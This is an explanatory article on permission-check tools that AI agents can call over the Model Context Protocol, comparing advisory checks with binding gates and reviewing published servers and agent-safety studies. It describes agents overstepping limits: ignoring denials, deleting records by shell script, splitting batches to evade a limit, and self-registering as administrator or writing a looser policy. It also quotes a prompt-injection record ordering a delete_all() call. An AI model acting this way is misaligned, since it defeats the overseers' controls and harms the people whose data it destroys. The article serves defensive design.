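# Permission Checks That AI Agents Can Call Before They Act

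## Agents, tools, policies and the question of permission

A permission check is a tool that an AI agent can call to find out whether it may take an action before taking it. The agent sends a description of the action to a separate program, which compares it with a set of rules and returns an answer such as "allow" or "deny". Developers often pair the check with another tool that refers the decision to a person. Whether these tools keep an agent within its limits depends on how the agent acts and which software can stop it.

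### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. When a model has no tools, it suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results, so software carries out the steps instead of the user.

Imagine a company that asks an agent to clean up old customer records. Its developers have given the agent two tools: `find_records` searches the customer database, and `delete_records` removes the records whose numbers it receives. The work goes round like this:

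1. The application that runs the agent sends the model one long text, which holds the request, the developers' standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and its arguments. Here the call names `find_records` and asks for accounts that closed before October 2019.
3. Software outside the model runs the search.
4. The application adds the result, a list of 412 record numbers, to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.
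5. The model produces its next tool call, `delete_records` with the 412 numbers, and the software deletes them. The loop ends when the model's output is an ordinary message with no tool call in it.

The model only writes a request to use the database, and other software then carries it out. A limit on the agent can therefore change what the model writes or stop the software from carrying out the request.

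The company also has a policy, a set of rules about which actions the agent may take, on what, and under which conditions. The agent may delete a record if the customer closed the account more than seven years ago and no legal hold (a duty to keep data because of a lawsuit) applies to it. It needs the records manager's consent to delete a batch of more than 500 records. Legal holds apply to three of the 412 records. Neither the request to clean up old records nor the search results include information about holds, so nothing in the agent's text shows that it is about to break a rule at step 5.

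### The Model Context Protocol

An agent can use a tool only if the application and the tool share a format for requests and results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for such a format. Its current version dates from 28 July 2026.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three roles. The host is the application that runs the model and holds the conversation. A server is a program that offers tools, on the same machine or over the internet. The host creates a client for each server to connect the two. In the example, the company's agent application is the host, and a server in front of the customer database offers `find_records` and `delete_records`. A separate server could provide a permission check.

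Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the two main messages for using tools. The client sends `tools/list` to request a server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. When the model has selected a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns a result, or an error message that the model can use to correct its next attempt.

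MCP tools are "model-controlled" by design, meaning the model decides which ones to call based on the user's request and the rest of its context. This includes tools that check permissions. A server can offer such a tool, with a description that strongly urges the model to use it, but nothing in `tools/list` or `tools/call` requires the model to call it.

Servers also cannot read the full conversation, which stays with the host, or inspect one another. A permission check on its own server therefore receives only the information about the planned deletion that is in the arguments, unless its developers connect it to another source.

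The July release of Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, so the protocol no longer carries information from one call to the next. A server that needs to connect two calls gives the model an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument in the later call. The specification's guidance describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", and says that a server with authenticated callers should check the caller's authorization on every call. So if a checker approves a deletion, MCP itself does not pass the approval to the database server, and someone has to build that link.

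The specification requires servers to validate their inputs and implement proper access controls. It only recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, so a host can conform to the requirements and still run every call without asking anyone. To ask the user something, a server can answer a call with a request for further input, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply attached.

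### Annotations are hints

An MCP server may attach labels, called annotations, to its tools. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing in its environment, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite rather than only add. `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, and `openWorldHint` marks a tool that deals with outside entities, as a web search does. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a client should assume by default that an unlabelled tool can modify its environment, may do so destructively, is not safe to repeat and deals with outside entities.

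A label such as "read-only" does not restrict what a tool can do. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the server's developers write them and nothing in the protocol compares them with the tool's behaviour. In a March post about annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a server that labels a tool read-only and then deletes the user's files. The post says of annotations in general, "They aren't enforcement." During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. The maintainers decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to believe its own labels, and a common use of them is to show the user a confirmation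 dialog before a destructive tool runs.

The maintainers also distinguish a hint from a contract. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If a safeguard works only when the label is true, they would put the safeguard in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead of the annotations.

Even an accurate annotation can't establish whether a particular action is permitted, because it describes the tool rather than one use of it. For example, `delete_records` carries the same `destructiveHint` whether the record dates from 2009 or last week, and whether or not it is under a legal hold. A Model Context Protocol proposal for "preflight checks" is listed as a draft, and it is still undecided whether annotations should be able to change from one call to the next. For now, developers can provide an ordinary tool that an agent calls to ask whether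 a particular action is permitted.

### Three places for the same rule

The company could put its rule about legal holds in the prompt, in a checker that the agent may call, or in a gate that every deletion must pass.

To put the rule in the prompt, the developers add a sentence to the standing instructions: "Never delete a record under a legal hold." The sentence works only by influencing what the model writes next. In the example it would not be enough, because the agent doesn't know which records are under a hold and would have to look that up before it could comply. Other text that the model reads can also weaken the rule's influence. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* describes a database record that contains an order to forget all previous instructions and call a tool named `delete_all()`. An agent that reads the record might then do so. Security engineers call this prompt injection,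 and a free-text note in a customer's file would be a likely place for it. Google Cloud recommends that developers enclose such content in tags and instruct the model never to treat it as a command. That is sensible, but the instruction is also part of the prompt, so it too works only by influencing what the model writes.

An agent with access to a checker can send a permission query, which is a tool call that checks whether a proposed action is within the policy without carrying it out. The checker compares the action with the policy and returns a verdict of allow, deny or escalate, usually with a reason. If it has access to the list of legal holds, it denies the batch of 412 and identifies the three records under hold, and the agent can drop them and submit a new query for the other 409. For a batch of 600, it would return "escalate", and the agent would refer the decision to the records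 manager. This is an advisory check, meaning that the agent can skip it or ignore its verdict. `delete_records` works exactly as before, so if the agent never sends the query, or calls `delete_records` despite the denial, all 412 records are deleted.

A binding gate is a check outside the agent that an action must pass before it can run. In the database example, a program between the agent and the database checks the record numbers in each `delete_records` call against the policy and refuses the call if any of them is under a hold. The agent does not need to ask for permission or know that the gate exists. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a deny policy that administrators can set to block calls to any tool without a read-only label.

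A gate is "binding" only for the actions that pass through it. If the agent can also run shell commands, and the machine holds a password for the database, a script can delete the records without calling `delete_records`. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, count 15 such paths from an agent's software to its effects. They call an action "bypassed" if it crosses neither an enforcement point nor any other block.

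### The part that decides and the part that blocks

Access-control engineering has separate names for these two jobs. A policy decision point, as NIST, the US standards institute, defines it, computes access decisions by evaluating the policies that apply. The entry for NIST's *policy enforcement point* describes the component that puts those decisions into effect when a subject requests access to a protected object. The decision point never blocks anything, and the enforcement point needs no understanding of the policy. For the example this gives:

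| Where the rule sits | Decision point | Enforcement point | Result if the agent calls `delete_records` on all 412 without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent | The agent | All 412 records disappear |
| Advisory check | The checker | The agent | All 412 records disappear |
| Binding gate | The checker behind the gate | The gate | The call fails and the records stay |

An advisory check thus moves the decision out of the agent but leaves enforcement to the agent. This would be odd in conventional access control. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard for messages between enforcement points and decision points, has the enforcement point send the query and the decision point answer it. The party that sends the query is supposed to control someone else's access, but an agent that asks about its own next action is both the enforcement point and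 the party requesting access.

Many engineers would use only a gate that blocks actions outside an agent's permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, advises developers to enforce an agent's scope somewhere they control rather than rely on the agent's good behaviour. On that view, an advisory check can't replace a gate, and any argument for adding the check has to depend on what the agent does with the answer.

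### The argument and its four conditions

There is such a case. The agent in the example has no wish to defy the legal holds; it lacks the information that they exist. Give it a way to ask, the argument goes, and it will stay within its limits. The conclusion follows only if four conditions hold:

1. The agent calls the check, instead of going straight from the search to the deletion.
2. The check sees the action that will run, so that a query about "some old records" does not stand in for the deletion of 412 particular ones.
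3. The verdict is right, which in this case requires an up-to-date list of legal holds and a correct reading of the seven-year rule.
4. The agent obeys the verdict, and after a denial does not delete the records by some other route.

The conditions form a chain. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the agent calls the check when it is about to do something that the policy forbids, and let *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ be the probabilities that each further condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. The check then works as intended with probability

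*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

If each of the four were, for illustration, 95 per cent, their product would be about 81 per cent, and the check would not work as intended for nearly one forbidden action in five. With a binding gate, the first and fourth conditions no longer depend on the agent for actions that pass through the gate. The gate still needs a correct verdict, and the action has to pass through it.

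## The tools a permission-check server offers

A permission-check server rarely offers only the permission query. Developers add tools for up to four related jobs: listing the rules that apply, asking a person for approval, finding out what that person decided, and reporting an incident. MCP defines none of these tools. As Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes, the protocol has no built-in step where software evaluates a policy before a call runs, so each developer invents the tool names, arguments and verdicts.

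Many of the published servers are small projects. PolicyGuard is a hackathon entry that its developer calls "my first MCP server project" in the project's README, which the Glama directory reproduces in *PolicyGuard*. Engrams and Delimit store a software project's decisions so that coding agents can look them up, and both include a permission check. ICME Preflight is a paid checking service. AgentOS lets users build and deploy agents by describing them to Claude. The Governed Agent MCP Stack is a small checker that runs on the user's own machine.

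### The permission query

PolicyGuard's query tool, `validate_action`, takes an action type, a target (usually a tool's name) and the agent's identifier. The agent may add the action's parameters and a sentence about why it needs the action. The server returns a JSON record in which `allowed` is true or false, `require_approval` marks an action that needs a person's consent, and `reason` explains the verdict. An `action_id` lets an auditor find the query in the log.

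According to the source code in Glama's *Validate Action Tool*, the server refuses an action if the agent's status is "suspended", if the target is on the agent's list of denied tools, or if the agent has a list of allowed tools that doesn't include the target. Otherwise, it goes through the policies and returns the first refusal it finds. If it finds none, it allows the action.

A permission query can have side effects. PolicyGuard registers any unknown identifier as a new agent with low trust. It logs each query, and after each refusal it also records a medium-severity "policy violation" with a note that the agent "attempted" the action. It does the same when a person must approve the action, because the code sets `allowed` to false in that case too. An agent that asks first, as instructed, therefore collects violations for actions it never took. Comparing agents by their violation counts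 would make this agent look worse than one that skips the query and so has no violations recorded.

Other servers use different names for the verdicts. The tool in Glama's *evaluate action* returns "auto", "approve" or "block". ICME Preflight returns "SAT" or "UNSAT", terms from formal logic for conditions that can or cannot all hold at once. It has no verdict for escalation. Each query for a verdict costs one cent with an account or ten cents without one, according to Glama's *icme-preflight-mcp*. A free tool, `check_relevance`, first tests whether the policy is relevant to the action.

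Servers also differ in what they do when no rule applies. PolicyGuard allows the action, while the Governed Agent MCP Stack denies it. If an administrator misspells a tool's name in a rule, PolicyGuard will let the action through and the Governed Agent MCP Stack will refuse it. The refusal is easier to notice, since somebody will complain. A check can also raise an error. Glama's *preflight_check* tool then "fails open", meaning that it records a warning and does not treat the error as a reason to refuse.

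### Listing the rules

A tool that lists rules takes a scope or a topic and returns the matching rules as text, normally without side effects. Engrams has one named `get_governance_rules`, according to its page on PyPI, the main Python package index. The Governed Agent MCP Stack has only `recent_decisions` for this purpose, which returns earlier verdicts, so an agent has to infer the rules from past refusals.

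An agent with the rules in its context can plan within them instead of proposing actions until the checker accepts one. But it then has to interpret the rules itself, which moves the decision from the checker back to the agent. Like a rule in the prompt, a list of rules also contains no facts about the case, such as which records are under a legal hold.

### Requesting approval and polling for the decision

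An approval tool takes a description of the action and the reason for the request, creates a record and notifies a person. It should return an identifier straight away, because the person may take hours to answer. The agent then polls by calling another tool with that identifier from time to time until the status changes from "pending" to "approved", "denied" or "expired". Since MCP no longer has sessions, the identifier connects the two calls.

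In AgentOS, an agent can request a person's approval by calling `request_approval`. According to the catalogue of tool descriptions kept by PolicyLayer, a company that sells an MCP gateway, the agent should use this tool when a policy requires human review or when the agent attempts something high-risk. The package's README in Socket's *agentos-mcp-server* describes notifications by email or Slack and a local folder where the server stores each request as a file. None of the package's ten tools is meant to return the person's decision. The closest is `audit_log`, which returns the history of an agent's actions and policy evaluations. Because requests are stored locally, an agent that can write files on the same machine may also be able to edit its own request.

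PolicyGuard and the Governed Agent MCP Stack can return the verdict that an action needs approval, but neither has a tool for requesting it. The Stack's developer tells users in Glama's *Governed Agent MCP Stack* that they must collect and validate the approval themselves before retrying the action.

The gateway design in Docker's *MCP access policies* needs neither tool. The agent makes its usual tool call, and the gateway sends a confirmation request to the user's client and forwards the call only after an explicit yes.

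### Reporting an incident

PolicyGuard's `report_incident` takes one of seven categories (such as "suspicious activity" or "data exfiltration"), one of four severity levels and a description. The calling agent can add the identifier of the agent involved, evidence and a recommended action. According to the tool descriptions on Glama, the server returns an incident number and a field showing whether it has suspended the agent.

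After an agent is suspended, PolicyGuard denies every `validate_action` query it makes. The agent's other tools still work because PolicyGuard doesn't control them. Suspension therefore affects only agents that keep asking for permission and obey the denial, and those are probably not the agents an administrator most wants to stop.

### A worked exchange

The following exchange is invented. The company with the old customer records runs a server with a query tool named `check_permission`. Its policy for `delete_records` has four rules, and the checker applies them in order and stops at the first one that matches:

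1. Deny if any record in the batch is under a legal hold.
2. Deny if any account in the batch is still open or closed within the last seven years.
3. Escalate to the records manager if the batch has more than 500 records.
4. Allow everything else.

For any other tool, the checker returns a denial. The agent has found 412 records and sends this query, in which three record numbers stand in for the full list:

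```json
{
  "name": "check_permission",
  "arguments": {
    "tool": "delete_records",
    "tool_arguments": {"record_ids": [10482, 10517, 10533]},
    "purpose": "User asked for a clean-up of old customer records"
  }
}
```

The checker looks up all 412 numbers in the legal department's list of holds and finds three of them there. Rule 1 matches, so it does not go on to the other rules:

```json
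{
  "query_id": "q-71",
  "verdict": "deny",
  "rule": 1,
  "reason": "3 of the 412 records are under a legal hold.",
  "blocked_ids": [10517, 22046, 38911]
}
```

The agent drops the three records and sends a new query with the other 409. Rule 1 no longer matches. For rule 2 the checker reads the closing dates from the database and finds that all 409 accounts closed before October 2019. Rule 3 does not match either, since 409 is below the limit, and the checker reaches rule 4:

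```json
{
  "query_id": "q-72",
  "verdict": "allow",
  "rule": 4,
  "reason": "409 records, no holds, all closed over seven years ago."
}
```

Nothing has happened to the records yet. The agent still has to call `delete_records`, and it has to send the same 409 numbers.

Suppose that the user later asks for another clean-up, and the search finds 600 records, all of them old enough and none under a hold. Rules 1 and 2 do not match, but rule 3 does:

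```json
{
  "query_id": "q-73",
  "verdict": "escalate",
  "rule": 3,
  "reason": "600 records exceed the limit of 500.",
  "approver": "records manager"
}
```

The agent passes `q-73` to the approval tool and leaves the records alone until the manager decides.

The order of the rules matters. If rule 3 came first, a batch of 600 that included a record under a legal hold would go to the records manager, who might approve a deletion that the policy forbids. The rules also have a gap. The checker evaluates each query on its own, so an agent could split the 600 records into two batches of 300 and get an "allow" for each.

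The checker looks up legal holds and closing dates in the company's own systems. The agent supplies only the tool's name, the record numbers and a purpose, which no rule uses. If the query had a field for whether a record is under legal hold, the agent would have to guess the answer.

### The same query on the published servers

None of the published servers could give the company's agent the denial in this exchange without changes. PolicyGuard accepts the record counts in its `parameters` field and logs them, but no rule uses them, so batches of 412, 409 and 600 records all get the same verdict. Delimit's tool has no field for them. According to Glama's *delimit_agent_check*, it takes only the name of a model, such as "claude", and a label for the action, such as "deploy".

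ICME Preflight takes a description of the action in ordinary language, up to 2,000 characters. A comma-separated list of 412 five-digit numbers is 2,471 characters long, so the agent would have to summarise the batch, and its summary would leave out any holds the agent doesn't know about. The tool's description also advises the agent to end with a claim such as "I assert this complies with the policy", to help the tool extract the relevant values. The developers advertise that the check "cannot be jailbroken" because a formal solver computes the verdict, but the solver can only work with the values it receives, which come from the agent's own text. The tool described in Glama's *govern_action* also relies on the agent's account, since it lets the agent state how risky its action is.

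Engrams compares a planned action with the decisions a software team has accepted. One rule in its documentation blocks any decision tagged "database" that mentions MongoDB, because the team has chosen PostgreSQL. This approach works better for questions about how to build software than for questions about particular records.

| Server | What the agent sends | What forces the agent to send it | Tools that can change the rules |
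|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | Action type, target, agent's identifier, optional parameters and context | Nothing | `create_policy`, `register_agent` |
| Delimit | Model name, action label | Nothing | None in the check itself |
| Engrams | A planned action | Nothing, but a second check follows the write | `log_governance_rule`, `review_amendment` |
| ICME Preflight | A description in words, a policy's identifier | Nothing | `make_rules` |
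| AgentOS | A request for approval | Nothing | `create_policy`, `attach_policy` |
| Governed Agent MCP Stack | Name of a capability, optional context | Nothing over MCP | None |

Two of these projects handle the case where an agent skips the check. According to PolicyLayer's *tool_check_planned_action*, the description of Engrams' query tool says that agents "SHOULD" call it before major changes. If they don't, a second check flags any conflict after the write. That is useful for an entry in a project's records, which a developer can correct, but it would come too late for deleted customer data. The README of the Governed Agent MCP Stack warns that an MCP client "can ignore the gate", and the project provides a Python wrapper for the tools. The wrapper applies the same policy and raises an error before the protected function runs, so the check is binding for any function that a developer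 wraps.

The most worrying tools are in the last column of the table. PolicyGuard's `create_policy` can replace an existing rule or switch it off, and the code in Glama's *Create Policy Tool* does not check who is calling. The log attributes the change to "guardian-system", whoever made it. `register_agent` lets the caller choose the trust level, up to "admin". After a denial, an agent with these tools could register itself as an administrator and send the same query again. In ICME Preflight, the agent names the policy that the checker should apply, so if it can also call `make_rules`, it can write a more lenient policy and name that one instead.

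An agent could do this without being malicious. If its task is to delete some records and it has a tool that removes the obstacle, using the tool may look like an ordinary step. The simplest precaution is to give the working agent only the query tool and keep the administrative tools for someone else. PolicyGuard's sample configuration lists all six tools as available to the agent, so an administrator could fix this by deleting the lines for `create_policy` and `register_agent`. Even then, an agent that knows the identifier of a more trusted agent could use it, because each agent writes its own identifier in its queries and the code doesn't verify it.

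### How the agent finds out about the check, and the cost in context

The agent learns that a check exists from text in its context, such as the tool's description, which should also specify when to call the tool. For example, the description of Glama's *compass_check* lists git pushes (which send code to a shared repository), deletes, publishes, deploys and anything else that is hard to reverse.

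Developers can also put the instruction to call the tool before acting in the agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions. For coding agents, Engrams includes a command, `engrams init`, that writes usage instructions into whichever file the user's coding tool reads, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules`, according to its current package page, PyPI's *Engrams*. The diagram in PolicyGuard's README shows an agent instructed to call `validate_action` before any action, but the README's sample system prompt omits this instruction and describes the tool only as a way to "check if actions are allowed".

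The descriptions of PolicyGuard's six tools run to about 7,000 characters. At the usual estimate of four characters to a token (the unit in which models process text), that is about 1,750 tokens, and the formal schemas of the arguments add more. The application sends the descriptions each time it runs the model, so a task with 20 runs would process about 35,000 tokens of them. Caching can lower the price, but the descriptions still take up space in the model's context. The query tool's description uses only about 250 of the 1,750 tokens, which is another reason to leave out the administrative tools.

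Servers with more tools use more tokens. One version of Delimit's README, on Glama, advertises 171 tools. Their descriptions would take up about 50,000 tokens if they averaged the same length as PolicyGuard's and the host loaded all of them.

A description can also be too short. The Governed Agent MCP Stack describes its query tool in seven words: "Evaluate and audit an intended tool capability." That takes about a dozen tokens, but it doesn't explain what a capability is or how to name one. The company's agent would have to guess at a name like `records.delete`. Since the server denies every name that is not in its policy, a wrong guess would look like a refusal.

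### Published tools and evidence

Publishing a permission-check tool is not evidence that agents with access to it stay within their limits. The READMEs of PolicyGuard, Engrams, AgentOS and the Governed Agent MCP Stack report no experiment comparing agents with and without the check. AgentOS advertises "0% policy violations" but describes no test that produced the figure.

A project's own examples may not work. PolicyGuard's README includes an example rule named "Block Deletes" that is supposed to deny every tool whose name begins with `delete_`. In the published code, a rule can cause a refusal only if it includes a condition about the agent's trust level. This rule has no such condition, so the server skips it and allows the deletion by default. This happens even though, according to the README, all 16 of the project's unit tests pass.

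Some developers do publish measurements. *Intaris* (Pytloun, 2026) describes a service that intercepts every tool call without waiting for the agent to ask. On the developer's own benchmark of 41 scenarios, the service raised no false alarms, missed no critical threats and had a reported F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 93.7 per cent. With no false alarms, that score implies that the service missed about one in eight of the cases it should have caught. Most projects offer less evidence than this, but the benchmark measures the checker's verdicts, not what an agent does when the check is optional.

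Directory listings can also be out of date. Conare's *Authensor MCP Server* still presents Authensor as an open-source safety toolkit with a policy engine, approvals and a single MCP tool, `execute_action`, which applies the policy and carries out the action in one call. But Authensor has retired the toolkit and now audits benchmarks and other evaluation software, according to the project's README in Glama's *authensor-mcp-server*. The firm has left the old code online for reference, so a company that followed Conare's listing could install a security tool that Authensor no longer maintains.

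## What an agent gains by asking first

A binding gate would protect the three records under legal hold whether or not the agent asked about them. Developers who add a permission query also expect that the agent will use it to plan around limits, revise refused plans, keep up with changing rules and leave a record of what it considered. Most of the relevant measurements come from enforced gates, where the agent never chose to ask.

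### Planning around a limit

Suppose the clean-up has three steps. The agent emails each customer to say that the company has erased their file, moves the invoices to an archive, and then deletes the records. A gate on `delete_records` blocks the last step because of the legal holds, but by then all 412 customers have received a false email. If the agent had sent a query first, it could have excluded the three records under hold before it emailed anyone.

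Whether to ask first depends on the cost of a late refusal. Let *q* be the probability that the gate would refuse the plan, *w* the cost of the work lost if it does, and *c* the cost of a query. If the query reliably predicts the gate's decision, asking first pays when

*q* × *w* > *c*.

If a query takes one tool call and a refusal would waste eight, asking first saves calls on average when the chance of refusal is above one in eight. Nobody can recall the 412 emails in the example, so the loss from a refusal, *w*, is much larger than the number of wasted tool calls suggests, and a query is worth sending even if a refusal is unlikely.

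An early query describes an unfinished plan. Before the search, the agent doesn't know which records it will want to delete. Even if it asks after the search, the legal department may add a hold before the deletion. A check at the moment of deletion is based on better information, and a gate already runs one then.

But some limits don't depend on the details. The agent can find out at the start that it may never use a certain tool, or that batches of more than 500 need consent. For the other limits, it can do the harmless steps first and send the query just before the first step it cannot undo, which here is the email. The gate then only has to catch anything that has changed since the query. Experiments that use only gates do not measure this benefit, because their agents learn of a limit only when they propose the forbidden call.

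### Repairing a refused plan

An agent can fix a denied batch if the denial identifies the three blocked records. Otherwise, it has to guess, try again or give up.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with an enforced gate. The study ran agents built on five Qwen models, of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. In one condition, the agents called their tools directly. In the other two, a gate checked every call against a formal version of the policy. When the gate refused a call, agents in one of these conditions were told only that the call had not run. In the other, they received the rule the call had broken and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

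| Model | No gate | Gate with bare denials | Gate with explained denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7 | 75.9 | 71.2 |
| All models | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

The gate with bare denials lowered task success by 3.8 points (p = 0.007, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the gate had no effect). With explained denials the loss was 1.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The 2.0-point difference between explained and bare denials is not statistically significant either (p = 0.13), so it is not clear that explaining denials reduced the loss.

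Compared with bare denials, explanations raised task success for four of the five models, by 2.2 to 5.8 points, but lowered it by 4.7 points for the largest model. Sankar and colleagues think the drop is mostly chance, since they ran each task only once per condition and the simulated customer did not always behave the same way. In 35 of the 43 tasks that the largest model solved only with bare denials, it received no denials in the explanation condition, so explanations can't have caused those failures.

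The evidence is clearer for what happens straight after a refusal. With explanations, agents more often met the missing requirement and then got the action through. They did this for 9.1 per cent of refused actions (48 times), compared with 5.5 per cent (34 times) without explanations (p = 0.02). The number of blocked calls also fell from 983 to 719. Even so, more than nine in ten refused actions were not recovered in this way. Some had no remedy, since 344 of the 1,613 policy denials in the two gated conditions concerned an action that the agent had already carried out or that the policy ruled out altogether.

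Explanations seem to matter more when the danger is an attack. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a guard model that examines every proposed tool call before it runs, without waiting for the agent to ask. When the guard finds a call unsafe, the agent receives the guard's analysis and can choose another step. They compared this with a system that ends the task as soon as it detects an attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with hostile instructions hidden in tool results, they measured these rates for an agent based on GPT-4o:

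| Response to an unsafe call | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return the guard's analysis | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Giving agents feedback instead of ending their tasks roughly doubled the number of completed tasks, with almost the same protection. The comparison is imperfect because the system that ended tasks also filtered its inputs separately. A second test, on another benchmark of injected instructions, varied only the content of the feedback. The share of attacks that succeeded was 86.5 per cent without a guard, 26.0 per cent when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7.0 per cent when it received the full analysis. Agents made much better use of warnings that came with reasons, though Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take the feedback into account.

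Feedback about attacks may not help much with ordinary business rules. When Sankar and colleagues tried the ToolSafe system on their customer-service tasks, the share of runs in which a forbidden call took effect fell only from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent, not a significant change. In both studies the check ran automatically, so the results show how much an explanation helps after a check, but not what an agent gains from being able to ask.

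Knowing the reason for a refusal can also help an agent get round a rule, for example by splitting the batch of 600 records. Withholding the reason would leave the gap in the rule and make legitimate fixes harder. A better remedy is a rule that counts all the deletions in a day. The gate in LeanGuard checked every revised call again, so an agent could not use a hint to get a forbidden call through, but an advisory check alone cannot block such a call.

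### Changing the rules without changing the agent

If the legal department adds a hold at 10:00, a permission check at 10:01 will take it into account, without anyone retraining the model or editing its prompt. The prompt also stays short. Listing 2,000 record numbers under hold would add about 3,000 tokens to every run of the model, while a denial that names three blocked records takes a few dozen.

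But an agent that doesn't know the rules will plan badly and discover them one refusal at a time, so developers may end up writing the rules into the prompt as well. The benchmark that Sankar and colleagues used already gives the agent a written policy, so their results show what a gate adds to a prompt, not that it could replace one. Developers can sensibly put the stable principles in the prompt ("some records are under legal hold, so check before you delete") and leave the changing facts to the checker.

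Some evidence suggests that a check at the time of action helps more than extra instructions. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. It compared safety instructions in the prompt with a gate that examined each proposed call, returned corrections and allowed up to two retries. The instructions changed the models' scores by between −0.3 and +5.5 points, while the gate raised them by 2.8 to 7.7 points and did better than the instructions for every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, adding the gate turned 30 of 151 failures into passes and 2 of 429 passes into failures.

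This gate was also enforced, and it checked for missing arguments, skipped tools and needless calls more than for breaches of permission. It ran on a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also helped write the scenarios and judged the results. Part of the gain may therefore come from the help of a capable model that applies the same standard of correctness as the judge.

Keeping the rules in one place also means that a mistake in them affects every agent at once. In LeanGuard, one retail rule allowed an agent to modify each order only once, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and contributed to 158 refusals. With the gate explaining its denials, task success fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent in retail but rose slightly in the other two domains. The strict rule may account for part of the fall in retail.

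### A record of what the agent considered

A log of permission queries includes deletions that an agent asked about and then dropped, which a log of completed actions would miss. If a company's agent asks every week about records under legal hold, an administrator can see that the search tool should leave them out. The purpose field in each query may also help explain why the agent asked about them.

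A gate can produce much of this record without the agent's cooperation. Sankar and colleagues used their gate's logs to sort all 1,613 policy denials by the remedy each needed. In 534 cases, the agent had called a tool that wasn't its own, nearly always one for the customer's phone. Another 298 needed an earlier step, such as confirming the customer's identity, and 185 needed the customer's approval. A developer could use these counts to decide which instructions to rewrite. A query log, by contrast, includes only what the agent chose to ask about, so an empty one could mean that the agent stayed within its limits or that it never checked them.

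The query log is more useful when compared with the action log. If `delete_records` ran on 409 records and no query covers them, the agent skipped the check. If a denial precedes the deletion of the same records, the agent ignored the verdict. Neither finding depends on the agent reporting honestly, as long as separate software keeps both logs. The logs will not prevent the deletion, but together they let a company measure how often its agents ask and obey, which it cannot do with the action log alone. An administrator must not treat every refused query as an offence, though PolicyGuard's log records them that way.

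### A pause before acting

Part of the benefit of a query might come from writing it. To ask about a deletion, the agent has to write out which records it wants to delete and why. That text becomes part of the context for its next step, and the agent may notice a mistake before the checker returns a verdict.

Anthropic's "think" tool, from March 2025, is early evidence for this. It takes one argument, a thought, and adds it to a log. It fetches no information and changes nothing else. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, writes that "This tool does nothing at all." Yet Anthropic reported remarkable improvements in how its Claude models used tools, including how well they followed policies. The test was τ-bench, which Learn Prompting describes as a set of simulated customer-service conversations with complex guidelines. The improvement came from combining the tool with example prompts,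 not from the tool alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new 'think tool' lets Claude take notes to solve complex problems*.

Since then, much of the benefit has been built into the models themselves. In a note added in December 2025, Anthropic recommends using "extended thinking" instead of a separate think tool in most cases. Extended thinking is a built-in feature that lets the model reason before it answers. Docker's *Think Tool* also describes the tool as unnecessary for models that can reason internally. A permission query that served only as a pause would therefore add less to a current model than to one from early 2025.

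Reasoning also cannot supply a missing fact. The customer-service agents in LeanGuard ran in thinking mode, and without a gate they still carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade. The company's agent could think about its 412 records for an hour without discovering the legal holds. To separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the verdict, an experiment would need a dummy check that accepts the query and returns no verdict. If agents did as well with the dummy as with the real checker, the pause would explain the gain.

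### An optional check inside a larger system

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of an agent that decides for itself whether to ask. Its system pairs an agent with written guidance and a guard model that judges whether an action is safe. The guidance consists of a safety prompt, lessons from past tasks, procedures, advice on permissions and a policy for interpreting the guard's verdicts. The agent can consult the guard through a tool named CheckGuard.

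The agent's instructions, reproduced in the appendix, list "optional safety checks" among the available aids. Before a consequential action, such as sending, deleting or publishing something, the agent must decide for itself whether the user authorised the exact target and details. It should call CheckGuard only if the action passes that test. The instructions forbid using the tool "to test a risky plan" and add that a "safe" verdict is not proof of authorisation.

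CheckGuard therefore does a different job from the company's `check_permission`. The agent decides on its own whether an action is permitted, and the guard then provides a second assessment of the risk. This order loses much of the planning benefit because the agent may ask only about actions it already believes are allowed.

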